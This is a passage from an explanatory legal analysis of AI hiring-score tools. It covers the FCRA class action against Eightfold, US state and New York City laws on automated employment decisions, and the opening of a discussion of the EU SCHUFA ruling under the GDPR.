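Eightfold's marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of those outcomes, so a high score may mean only that employers tended to choose similar people.

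The Match Score rates a candidate's fit with one job, so it is not itself a trait score. But the platform also produces trait scores if, as Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says, it labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a person reads their applications.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product-manager jobs at PayPal through links that contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik, who has managed projects for more than ten years, applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days after one of her applications. Neither woman got an interview.

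Both plaintiffs say they never received a separate written notice about a report, a copy of it before they were rejected, or a chance to correct it. They have never seen their scores, so they cannot point to a mistake, but their FCRA claim does not require one. They claim that Eightfold violated the statute by supplying reports without requiring employers to certify that they would follow its rules and without telling employers what those rules were.

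### Eightfold's account

Eightfold denies gathering most of this data. Its spokesperson, Kurt Foeller, said the product uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" and that the company does not scrape social media (Kulp, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, 2026). In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold described itself as a maker of software that employers build into their HR systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It added in July that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

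The applicants allege only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected their locations and browsing data. Lawyers use that phrase for things they suspect but can't yet show. The engineer's description of the three stages includes neither kind of data. The allegation about professional websites is better supported, because the applicants cite Eightfold's own privacy policy and marketing. Gizmodo's *Job Seekers Want to Know What the Hell Is Going On* lists the score's inputs as job postings, the employer's desired skills, applications and, in some cases, LinkedIn. If candidates supplied their own LinkedIn profiles, that list would be consistent with Foeller's statement.

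### Who evaluates the applicant?

A consumer reporting agency has to "assemble or evaluate" information about people. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, has held that the maker of a scoring program might not be the one who evaluates. Eightfold might therefore not be a consumer reporting agency on this ground, even if scoring a CV counts as evaluating it.

That case, *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), concerned Desktop Underwriter, a program that Fannie Mae licenses to the lenders it buys home loans from. The lender enters a borrower's details and imports her credit reports, and the program shows whether the loan is eligible for Fannie Mae to buy. The program wrongly indicated that the Zabriskies, a couple trying to refinance their home, had been through a foreclosure. The court held that the lender had assembled and evaluated the information by using the program,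 and that Fannie Mae had only made the program. FTC staff had taken a similar view of software sellers in 2011.

*Zabriskie* is a close precedent for Eightfold. Desktop Underwriter applied criteria that Fannie Mae had written, much as the Match Score applies Eightfold's model, but the court still treated the lender as the evaluator. A vendor could rely on the case with some confidence if it scores only what the employer sends it and uses settings the employer controls.

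The applicants have a better case if Eightfold adds information it gathered itself. They allege that it supplements applicants' profiles from public sources, keeps their data after they apply and uses it to evaluate them and other people for other jobs. In *Zabriskie*, the lender obtained the credit reports. A vendor that looks up Dana's conference talks and adds them to her profile has assembled information about her, no matter who runs the software.

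The CFPB drew a similar line in an October 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring. The applicants quote the agency's view that a developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, including public data and data from its other customers. The agency also said that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could count as assembling or evaluating it.

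The point about training goes further than the one about outside data. Suppose Dana's vendor trains its model on data about a million hotel workers, then scores her using only her own answers. The vendor has gathered information about those workers, but the hotel receives a score only for Dana. A judge might reasonably ask what the vendor gathered about her. The applicants can reply that her score depends on the other workers' data as well as her answers, so the hotel could not have produced it from its own records.

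An example in the FTC's 2016 report on big data also helps the applicants. A company sends a consumer's credit application, without her name, to an analytics firm, which assesses the creditworthiness of people with similar habits and postcodes. The FTC thought the firm's analysis would probably be a consumer report, even though the company had supplied the consumer's details. But *Zabriskie* came later and, unlike the FTC's report, binds the court.

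Jon Polenberg, a lawyer who represents businesses, gives the broadest version of the toolmaker argument in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He argues that a developer should not be responsible for "furnishing" a report, because software only responds when someone activates it and the developer does not choose whom to assess or control how an employer uses the result. That reasoning would also excuse credit bureaus, which produce a report when a lender asks for one and don't choose the borrower. His comparison with database software is also weak, because a database that stores CVs does not rank them.

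His practical questions are more useful. He would ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled what data went in and how long it was kept. The answers could be found in contracts and technical records, but Gonzalez Rogers can't weigh such evidence on a motion to dismiss.

### Does Eightfold supply reports to third parties?

The vendor must also assemble or evaluate the information *in order to* supply consumer reports to third parties. *Zabriskie* is less helpful to Eightfold on this point, because the court's second reason for its decision was that Fannie Mae's purpose was to decide which loans it would buy itself. Eightfold does not hire the people it scores, and employers pay for its software because it helps them decide whom to hire.

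In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, another appeals-court decision from 2019, the vendor lacked that purpose. Thomson Reuters sold a research database and told customers not to use it for employment decisions. An employer used it anyway and rejected a man because of a false record. The court held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had not intended to supply consumer reports and had taken real steps to prevent that use. A company that sells hiring software can't make the same argument, because it intends its product to be used for employment decisions.

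Eightfold can still argue that no third party is involved. If PayPal gives Eightfold an application and gets back a score, Eightfold may be working within PayPal's own hiring process, like a contractor. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that courts could see the platform as little different from an employer's internal scoring tool if employers supply most of the inputs.

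That defence could help a vendor avoid the FCRA but make the vendor easier to sue for discrimination. The more Eightfold presents its software as part of the employer's own decision-making, the more Eightfold resembles the employer's agent, which is what the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* say Workday is.

### Does a prediction describe a person?

A consumer report must bear on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters. Eightfold has written that the Match Score "is not a stand-alone score for a candidate", because it compares the candidate with the requirements of one job, so the same person could get 4.5 for one job and 2 for another.

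This distinction has limits. The 2 is based partly on information about her skills and career, and the employer uses it to make a decision about her. A credit score is also a prediction, and lenders routinely obtain them in consumer reports. ZwillGen points out that the FCRA has long covered reports containing interviews, opinions and accounts of someone's reputation, and that using an algorithm does not by itself exempt an evaluation from the statute.

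*Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015) gives Eightfold some support. LinkedIn let recruiters search for people who had worked at a company at the same time as a candidate and might give a reference. The candidates sued, saying the search results were consumer reports. A federal magistrate judge in Northern California dismissed the claim, partly because a list of a candidate's possible former colleagues contains little information about the candidate's character. The judge also thought LinkedIn had marketed the search as a way to find references, not to decide whether a candidate was suitable for a job.

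Neither point applies easily to a Match Score, or at all to a label such as "team player". An employer that reads "introvert" next to Bhaumik's name has received a statement about her personality. A vendor's passion score for Dana would meet this part of the definition more clearly than a Match Score, so vendors of trait scores could face liability even if a court ruled that a Match Score measures only fit.

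### The exclusion for first-hand dealings

The FCRA excludes from its definition of a consumer report any report that contains information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report. A shop that tells a credit bureau that a customer paid late is reporting its own experience with him, so its statement is not a consumer report. Epstein Becker Green lists the exclusion among the threshold questions the court will have to resolve.

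The judge in *Sweet* applied it because the candidates had given LinkedIn their work histories to publish. Kistler also submitted her application through an Eightfold web page, but she was applying to PayPal and did not ask Eightfold to publish anything or to rate her. It is hard to describe a prediction of her success as an account of her dealings with Eightfold.

The word "solely" creates another difficulty, because one fact from PayPal's personnel records or a public website could take the report outside the exclusion. This argument is also in some tension with Eightfold's main defence, because the exclusion protects "the person making the report" and Eightfold says it makes no reports. A defendant may argue in the alternative, but the exclusion looks like the weaker argument.

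ZwillGen suggests a related defence, that applicants who supply most of the data control what the algorithm screens. Although Kistler decides what to put in her CV, she doesn't control how a model compares it with PayPal's best employees. She has never seen that comparison, so she can't correct it.

### The withdrawn circular and wilfulness

The CFPB withdrew its circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Epstein Becker Green notes that this did not change the statute. The circular never bound courts, and a judge may still find its reasoning persuasive. The withdrawal matters more for how much money is at stake, because the FCRA treats wilful and negligent violations very differently.

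A plaintiff who proves a negligent violation can recover only her actual losses, and Kistler would find it hard to show that she would have got the PayPal job if she had seen her score. For a wilful violation, a plaintiff can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court may add punitive damages. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that "wilful" includes reckless violations, but that a company is not reckless if it followed a reasonable though mistaken reading of the statute.

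*Zabriskie* gives Eightfold a respectable basis for thinking that the FCRA did not cover it. The applicants reply that the statute is clear and that Eightfold knew about the published guidance. The timing weakens their point about guidance, because the circular was in force for less than seven months and both women made the applications they describe in detail after the CFPB had withdrawn it. Other members of the proposed class may have applied while it was in force. Eightfold could therefore lose the argument about consumer reports and still owe little, because it had reasonable grounds for its mistake.

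### Standing

To sue in federal court, people need standing, which requires a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them sue over the error, because theirs were the only reports the bureau had sent to other companies. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold sent their scores to employers. If some employers never opened the scores, Eightfold could argue that those applicants are like the other 6,332 people in *TransUnion*.

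The Ninth Circuit has ruled both ways on whether job applicants can sue over missing or defective paperwork. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), it let an applicant sue because the employer had added a liability waiver to the form on which he agreed to a background check. In *Dutta v. State Farm* (2018), an applicant had not received his credit report in time to respond, but the court found no concrete harm because a response would not have changed the outcome. The two women suing Eightfold can't yet show that seeing their scores would have changed anything, but they can argue that this is because nobody has shown them the scores, and that secretly disclosing a personal profile is itself a harm.

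Winning on standing might not help Eightfold much. Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court, and a federal judge who finds no standing in a case moved this way must normally send it back without deciding who is right. California's courts do not apply the federal standing rule, but a state appeals court held in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022) that a job applicant suing under the FCRA needed a real injury there too. Eightfold could therefore make a similar argument in state court.

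### The possible cost

The women also sued under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) of 1975, which covers reports on character and personal characteristics. It imposes similar duties, with some stricter rules about what applicants must be told.

| Claim | Amount for each person | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| FCRA, negligent violation | Actual losses | No |
| FCRA, wilful violation | Actual losses, or $100 to $1,000 | Possible |
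| ICRAA, individual lawsuit | Actual losses or $10,000, whichever is more | Possible if grossly negligent or wilful |
| ICRAA, class action | Actual losses | Possible if grossly negligent or wilful |

The California statute's $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. A hundred Californians who sued separately could therefore claim $1 million in total, while a class of 100,000 would have to prove what each person had lost. The applicants also rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. That is difficult to show because the applicants paid Eightfold nothing.

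The largest risk is therefore a nationwide FCRA class. The applicants want to represent everyone in the United States whose job application went through Eightfold's evaluation tools within the time limits for suing. They have put the number only at "more than 100", since Eightfold holds the records. If it were 100,000 and the violations were wilful, the damages would be:

100,000 × $100 = $10 million, up to 100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

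Punitive damages could be even larger. The jury in *TransUnion* awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages to four times the statutory amount, and the Supreme Court later narrowed the class. At that ratio, $100 million in statutory damages would add $400 million in punitive damages, for a total of $500 million. The FCRA sets no maximum for a class action.

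Apart from *Safeco*, Eightfold's best way to reduce these figures may be to challenge the class. Whether it obtained certifications from employers has much the same answer for every applicant, but whether it added outside information may vary, particularly if it used LinkedIn only in some cases. If the court decides that outside information is what makes a vendor a consumer reporting agency, Eightfold could argue that nobody can identify the class without checking applications one by one.

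### If a court treats scores as consumer reports

Kistler and Bhaumik sued only Eightfold, but employers have FCRA duties of their own. Suppose Dana's hotel chain scored 10,000 applicants without ever asking for their written permission, and a court decided that the passion scores were consumer reports. If the chain's failure was wilful, it could owe the applicants $1 million to $10 million, regardless of the vendor's liability. Epstein Becker Green warns that *Kistler* could draw in Eightfold's customers, and that employers should look closely at contracts in which the vendor caps its liability at the subscription fee and promises nothing about compliance.

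The hotel also could no longer email rejections as soon as the scores came in, because it would first have to send applicants copies of their reports and wait for replies. ZwillGen expects the work to be substantial and notes that no state AI hiring law requires nearly as much. But background-check companies already follow these procedures, and software that can score 10,000 people can presumably send them their scores. Handling disputes over the scores would be harder, as it would have been for Predictim.

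A vendor could try to stay outside the statute by using only the employer's data, keeping each customer's records separate and leaving the settings to the employer. Those changes would strengthen its argument under *Zabriskie* and protect applicants' privacy, but they would not make a passion score more valid. Pauline Kim, the law professor who found in earlier work with Hanson that the FCRA's procedures were a poor fit for this kind of data, told Kulp that a win for the applicants could make vendors more open about their data and more careful about accuracy. She thought the transparency would still be too limited to ensure that the systems were fair.

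## State and city laws on automated hiring in the United States

Title VII, the ADA and the FCRA predate the software that employers now use to grade applicants, so courts have had to work out how these laws apply to it. Since 2020, New York City and several states have written rules specifically for this software. Most of these rules require employers to tell applicants about the software, and the newest also give rejected applicants ways to question the result. The table applies the main rules to Dana, whose hotel rejected her automatically after its vendor gave her 2 out of 5 for passion.

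| Law | Does it cover the passion score? | Bias testing | Dana's rights after rejection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (2023) | Yes, if the score outweighs every other factor | Yearly independent audit | Information about the data, on request | City; up to $1,500 per violation |
| Illinois video-interview law (2020) | Yes, if AI analyses a recorded video | Race data to the state in some cases | Deletion of the video | No penalty stated |
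| Illinois HB 3773 (January 2026) | Yes, if AI produced it | Not required | None specific to AI | State agency and applicants |
| California civil-rights rules (October 2025) | Yes | Counts as evidence | None specific to AI | State agency and applicants |
| California privacy rules (January 2027) | Yes, unless a person genuinely reviews it | Not required | Explanation on request | State; about $8,000 per intentional violation |
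| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Yes, if it affects the decision | Not required | Notice, correction of facts, human review | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation |
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | Yes, but only for intentional discrimination | Can support a defence | None | Attorney general; up to $200,000 per violation |

Coverage can also depend on how the vendor calculates the score. The New York, Illinois and Texas laws focus on AI and similar techniques, so they may not cover a questionnaire in which a psychologist fixed the points for each answer in advance. California's civil-rights rules and Colorado's act cover computation more generally, so they would probably apply to a computer-scored test like the one Kyle Behm took at Kroger.

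### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 covers an "automated employment decision tool". The start of the definition, quoted in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), requires a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The tool must also produce a simplified output, such as a score, that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion.

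The city's rules interpret that last phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Dana's hotel meets this test because it considered only her fit score. If a recruiter had given the score and her CV equal weight, the law would not have applied, even if she had been denied an interview because of the score.

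According to Thrift's *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, so Dana would learn in advance that the hotel was scoring her passion, but she would not learn her score. She could ask for a different kind of assessment, but this law would not require the hotel to offer one.

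The employer must also commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. For a tool that scores people, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. Dividing that share by the highest-scoring group's share gives the impact ratio:

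impact ratio = share of the group above the median ÷ share of the highest-scoring group above the median

The auditor calculates the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has still completed its audit. But the published figure could help a rejected applicant bring a disparate-impact claim.

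A good ratio does not show that the score measures anything. If the vendor replaced its passion model with a random number generator, about half of every group in a large sample would score above the median. Every ratio would then be close to 1, even though the scores contained no information about passion or job performance.

The ratio can also understate the gap at an employer's own pass mark. If men score 0.20 standard deviations higher than women on average, a pass mark that 20% of men reach may be reached by only about 15% of women. The ratio of those selection rates is 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold. But the audit compares the shares who score above the median, which are about 54% of men and 46% of women if equal numbers apply, so it reports a ratio of 0.85. When the tool itself selects applicants, the city's rules require auditors to compare selection rates instead, but many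 vendors supply only the score and let the employer set the pass mark.

Auditors do not have to examine age or disability, which are central to *Mobley v. Workday* and the complaints against Aon. An audit therefore offers little help to someone whose depression lowered her cheerfulness score.

In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). RiskTemplate reports that city officials had found one breach among 32 companies, while DiNapoli's auditors found 17 possible ones. According to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city struggled to identify breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The narrow definition makes this problem worse, because an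 employer that decides its software falls outside the law has no reason to publish anything.

The city accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and several advisers expect stricter enforcement. As of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have announced a fine under the law. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unaudited use and each applicant who received no notice can count as a separate violation, so a large employer's total could be substantial.

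### Illinois: notice without settled rules

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act applies when an employer asks applicants to record interviews and uses AI to analyse them. Before Dana recorded her answers, the hotel would have to explain how the AI worked and what general types of characteristics it assessed, and get her consent. If she asked, the hotel would have to delete the video within 30 days. The act does not require the hotel to offer another kind of interview if she refused, and it would not apply if she typed her answers.

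An employer that relies solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of those who advance and those who do not. The state then checks the data for racial bias. These reports reflect the employer's actual decisions more closely than New York's comparison with the median does, but they do not cover sex, age or disability. The rule also gives employers an incentive to add a cursory human check so that they no longer rely "solely" on the software.

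HB 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act from January 2026, covers AI in employment much more broadly. It defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Gage, Evans and colleagues, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*, 2026). A model that predicts passion from recorded answers clearly fits this definition. Employers may not use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use zip codes as a proxy for one (Inside Privacy, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment*, 2026). They must also give notice that they use AI.

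The statute's emphasis on effects makes it useful to applicants now that the federal government opposes disparate-impact claims. The statute does not specify whether an employer can defend a discriminatory effect by showing that the score predicts job performance. Illinois courts may allow that defence because they often follow federal employment cases.

The notice duty remains vague. On 15 May 2026 the Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules on when and how employers must give notice (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026). JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* (2026) describes only this draft, despite its title. The draft would have covered employers and their agents, including recruiters. The department withdrew it within weeks, citing the need for "continued collaboration with other state agencies" (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

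The withdrawal left the statute in force, as Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) stresses. No replacement rules appear to have followed. A cautious employer could tell applicants which product it uses, what the product assesses and what part it plays in the decision. This is more than a court might require, but failing to give notice can itself be a violation.

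### California's two sets of rules

California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025 (California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025)). They apply the state's existing discrimination statute to any computational process that makes or helps with an employment decision. Their examples include computer-based tests that measure "personality traits, aptitude, attitude and/or cultural fit" (CalChamber's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems*). A vendor therefore cannot plausibly argue that a score for passion or attitude is too subjective to be covered.

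California's regulations make bias testing, or its absence, relevant evidence when an applicant claims discrimination, although *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) lists testing as a requirement. A court can consider how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about the results. An employer that finds a gap between groups and keeps using the score could therefore be worse off than one that finds the same gap and changes vendors.

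The regulations do not require a notice or explanation, but employers must keep the data from automated decisions for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). Applicants in *Mobley* have struggled to obtain such data. The duty to keep it does not guarantee that applicants can get it, but it reduces the chance that an employer will have deleted Dana's score before she sues.

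Vendors' liability is only partly settled. The regulations treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs a function that employers traditionally perform, and they give applicant screening as an example. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that the council left the wider question of software developers' liability to the legislature. A vendor that runs the scoring and rejects applicants for the hotel faces more legal risk than a company that only licenses the underlying model.

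Separate rules from the state's privacy agency apply to automated hiring decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a person's judgement, and ZwillGen notes that they exclude systems whose output receives meaningful human review. They also apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy statute (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The statute generally covers companies with annual revenue above about $27 million or large-scale dealings in personal data, so it usually would not cover a hotel with 40 employees.

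A large chain that rejected Dana automatically would have to tell her about the software beforehand and, if she asked, explain its logic and how it affected the result. She would also have a right to opt out of the automated decision, but the chain could refuse in two cases. The first is if it lets her appeal to a person with authority to change the decision. The second is if it uses the software solely to assess her ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

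### Colorado's explanation and human review

Colorado passed the first broad US statute on discrimination by AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, the new law drops requirements including reasonable care to prevent discrimination, risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments.

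Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), focuses on explaining decisions. It applies when software's output, such as a score or ranking of people, is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. It covers jobs that create an employer-employee relationship, so it might not have helped an occasional babysitter whom Predictim rated.

Employers must give notice before they use the software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, they must describe in plain language the part the software played and explain how to find out the software's name, its developer and the sources of the data. They must also explain the applicant's rights to correct factual errors and request a human review.

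The right to correct facts does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Dana could correct a mistake in her transcript but not her score of 2 for passion, though the FCRA might let her dispute that score as unverifiable.

Human review could do more for her. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output, so someone at the hotel would have to listen to her answers. But employers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a chain rejects 9,000 people, 5% ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take 150 hours in total. That seems manageable for a large chain, but neither side can be sure how the attorney general would judge a smaller employer.

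The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August 2026, would make the rejection notice much more informative. An employer would have to give specific reasons, disclose any score that was a principal reason and identify the personal data behind it. Dana might learn from her notice that she scored 3.25 against a pass mark of 3.5, mainly because the software inferred low passion from her recorded answers. An employer that could not accurately explain the main reasons would violate the disclosure duty.

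Under the draft, if Dana failed because her short answers contained too little information to judge her, the hotel would also have to tell her so and describe what else it needed. If a five-point scale recorded "cannot tell" as a low score, the hotel could not tell from the score alone whether she had answered badly or given too little information. The department revised the draft in October, so the final wording may differ on these points.

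*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The rules presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. Seyfarth, describing earlier versions of the rules, noted that employers could need evidence that a person had exercised independent judgement. A recruiter who glances at a red label and clicks "reject" will have little such evidence. Recording why an applicant with a low score deserved an interview would give the recruiter a much better case.

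### Who pays in Colorado

Vendors must give employers instructions for use and human review, describe the categories of training data and disclose known limitations, but they need not run new tests. A vendor that has never checked its passion score on people who stammer may have no known limitation to report, so the duty could favor vendors that don't test. The August draft would require disclosures to give employers accurate expectations, which might at least make it harder to describe an untested score as reliable.

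The act allows a court to hold the vendor, the employer or both liable for discrimination under state law, with fault divided between them. This seems to make it easier to sue a vendor than under Title VII, where the applicants in *Mobley* must show that Workday is an agent. A vendor could reply that the act creates no new right to sue, so a vendor is liable only if Colorado's existing discrimination law already covers it. A vendor is not liable under this section if the employer used the software in a way the vendor did not intend, advertise or configure.

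Suppose Dana wins $600,000 and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor for its scoring model and 30% to the hotel for its weights. The vendor's share is $420,000 and the hotel's is $180,000. A contract cannot make either company indemnify the other for the other's part in a violation of Colorado discrimination law, apart from an exception that protects vendors against unintended uses. A vendor with strong bargaining power therefore cannot simply transfer its share to a small hotel, though either company can still buy insurance.

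Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice or a refused human review. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, and the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to GLACIS. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated or cannot be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the state will probably bring few cases, and those are likely to involve large employers or widespread complaints.

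### Texas, Connecticut and Maryland

Texas forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. The law applies to vendors as well as employers. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so if the hotel's passion score halves the selection rate for women, the attorney general needs further evidence that the vendor or hotel meant to exclude them. The law allows penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing may have a defence. Private employers do not have to notify applicants, and applicants cannot sue under the law.

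The Texas law's intent requirement protects a vendor from a claim under that law, but not from a Title VII claim or a similar claim in another state. The law also does not cover models that pick up supervisors' bias from their ratings, unless someone intended that result.

The first duties under Connecticut's SB 5, also called the CART Act, took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. One requires employers to disclose in formal layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. This disclosure would not tell Dana why the hotel refused her an interview.

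Since 2020, Maryland has required employers to get an applicant's signed consent before using facial-recognition software to create a facial template during an interview. A vendor that scores only transcripts avoids this requirement and most of the risk under Illinois's biometric-privacy statute.

### Which laws require evidence that a score works

California's privacy rules come closest to making validity a condition of using a trait score. If the hotel refuses Dana's opt-out, it must either offer a human appeal or use software that works for assessing her ability to do the job. Software that gave random scores would not qualify. A study showing that high scorers get better guest reviews would help the hotel, even if the score had little to do with passion, because the software only has to be useful for assessing job ability.

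California's civil-rights rules can make a score's validity matter, because an employer must justify a score that disproportionately excludes a protected group, much as it would under Title VII. That duty does not apply to a worthless score that excludes every group equally. Colorado would require the hotel to explain such a score, and New York would require it to publish the score's impact ratios, but neither requires a study showing that high scorers are more passionate or better at the job.

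This is partly deliberate. Employers may hire for foolish reasons as long as they do not break discrimination or other laws. Small employers would also struggle to validate every trait they score. But a published bias audit may give applicants the impression that someone has checked the score itself. It would be more accurate to say that the auditor compared groups but did not test whether the score measured the named quality.

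### Conflicting rules and federal pre-emption

Business groups object that employers must now analyse the same software several times. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argues that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. Suppose a recruiter receives Dana's score, listens to all her answers and agrees that she should not advance. California's privacy rules probably do not apply, because a person genuinely reviewed the result. Colorado's law presumes that the score influenced the decision, and New York's law applies only if the recruiter gave the score more weight than anything else.

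The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, makes a related complaint about cost and timing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado for at least 12 months between publishing the rules and applying them, or a grace period. The state had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise did not bind future decisions. Officials had also published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

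The complaint about timing is fair, because Colorado adopted its final rules 43 days before they take effect, and a small employer may depend on its vendor for most of the information. The complaint that the laws conflict is weaker, because their duties differ but seldom contradict each other. An employer can keep its records for four years, give the earliest required notice and offer human review everywhere, although that costs more than following each state's minimum. Consumer groups wanted Colorado to go further, and EPIC urged the state in October to strengthen the rules.

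A federal law could replace these separate requirements, but Congress does not appear to have passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's 2024 act and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost federal funding can influence state legislators.

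In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI act, and the Justice Department sided with the company. Epstein Becker Green's *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) describes the dispute and the replacement law. Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce the old act while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Mills reported in October that the litigation was continuing, but no court appears to have blocked the new act.

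Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. An employer could combine that exception with the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning to argue that, if adjusting a score to narrow a racial gap is intentional discrimination, Illinois's penalty for the gap pushes employers to violate federal law. Illinois could answer that the employer is free to drop the score or choose a better one. The employer's argument is much weaker against Colorado's disclosure duties, because telling Dana that she scored 2 out of 5 does not require the hotel to treat anyone differently by race.

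## Europe: the SCHUFA ruling and the AI Act

In the EU, an applicant can challenge a trait score under the GDPR without proving discrimination or showing that the score is a consumer report. The leading ruling came from a loan dispute.

### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday says of the employers that use its software.

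Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA had made such a decision or had only helped the lender to make one. The answer in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court went through three conditions:

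1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone's future behaviour.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation was a form of profiling, and nobody disputed that it met this condition.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases.

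The CJEU also wanted to make sure people could get an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank generally could not because it would not have the information. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

### From lending to hiring

The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision, so the SCHUFA ruling extends easily to hiring. Suppose Dana had applied to a hotel in Munich. The vendor's software calculated Dana's fit score of 3.25 without human help. The score was more closely linked to the refusal than in SCHUFA's case, because the hotel automatically rejected everyone below 3.5.

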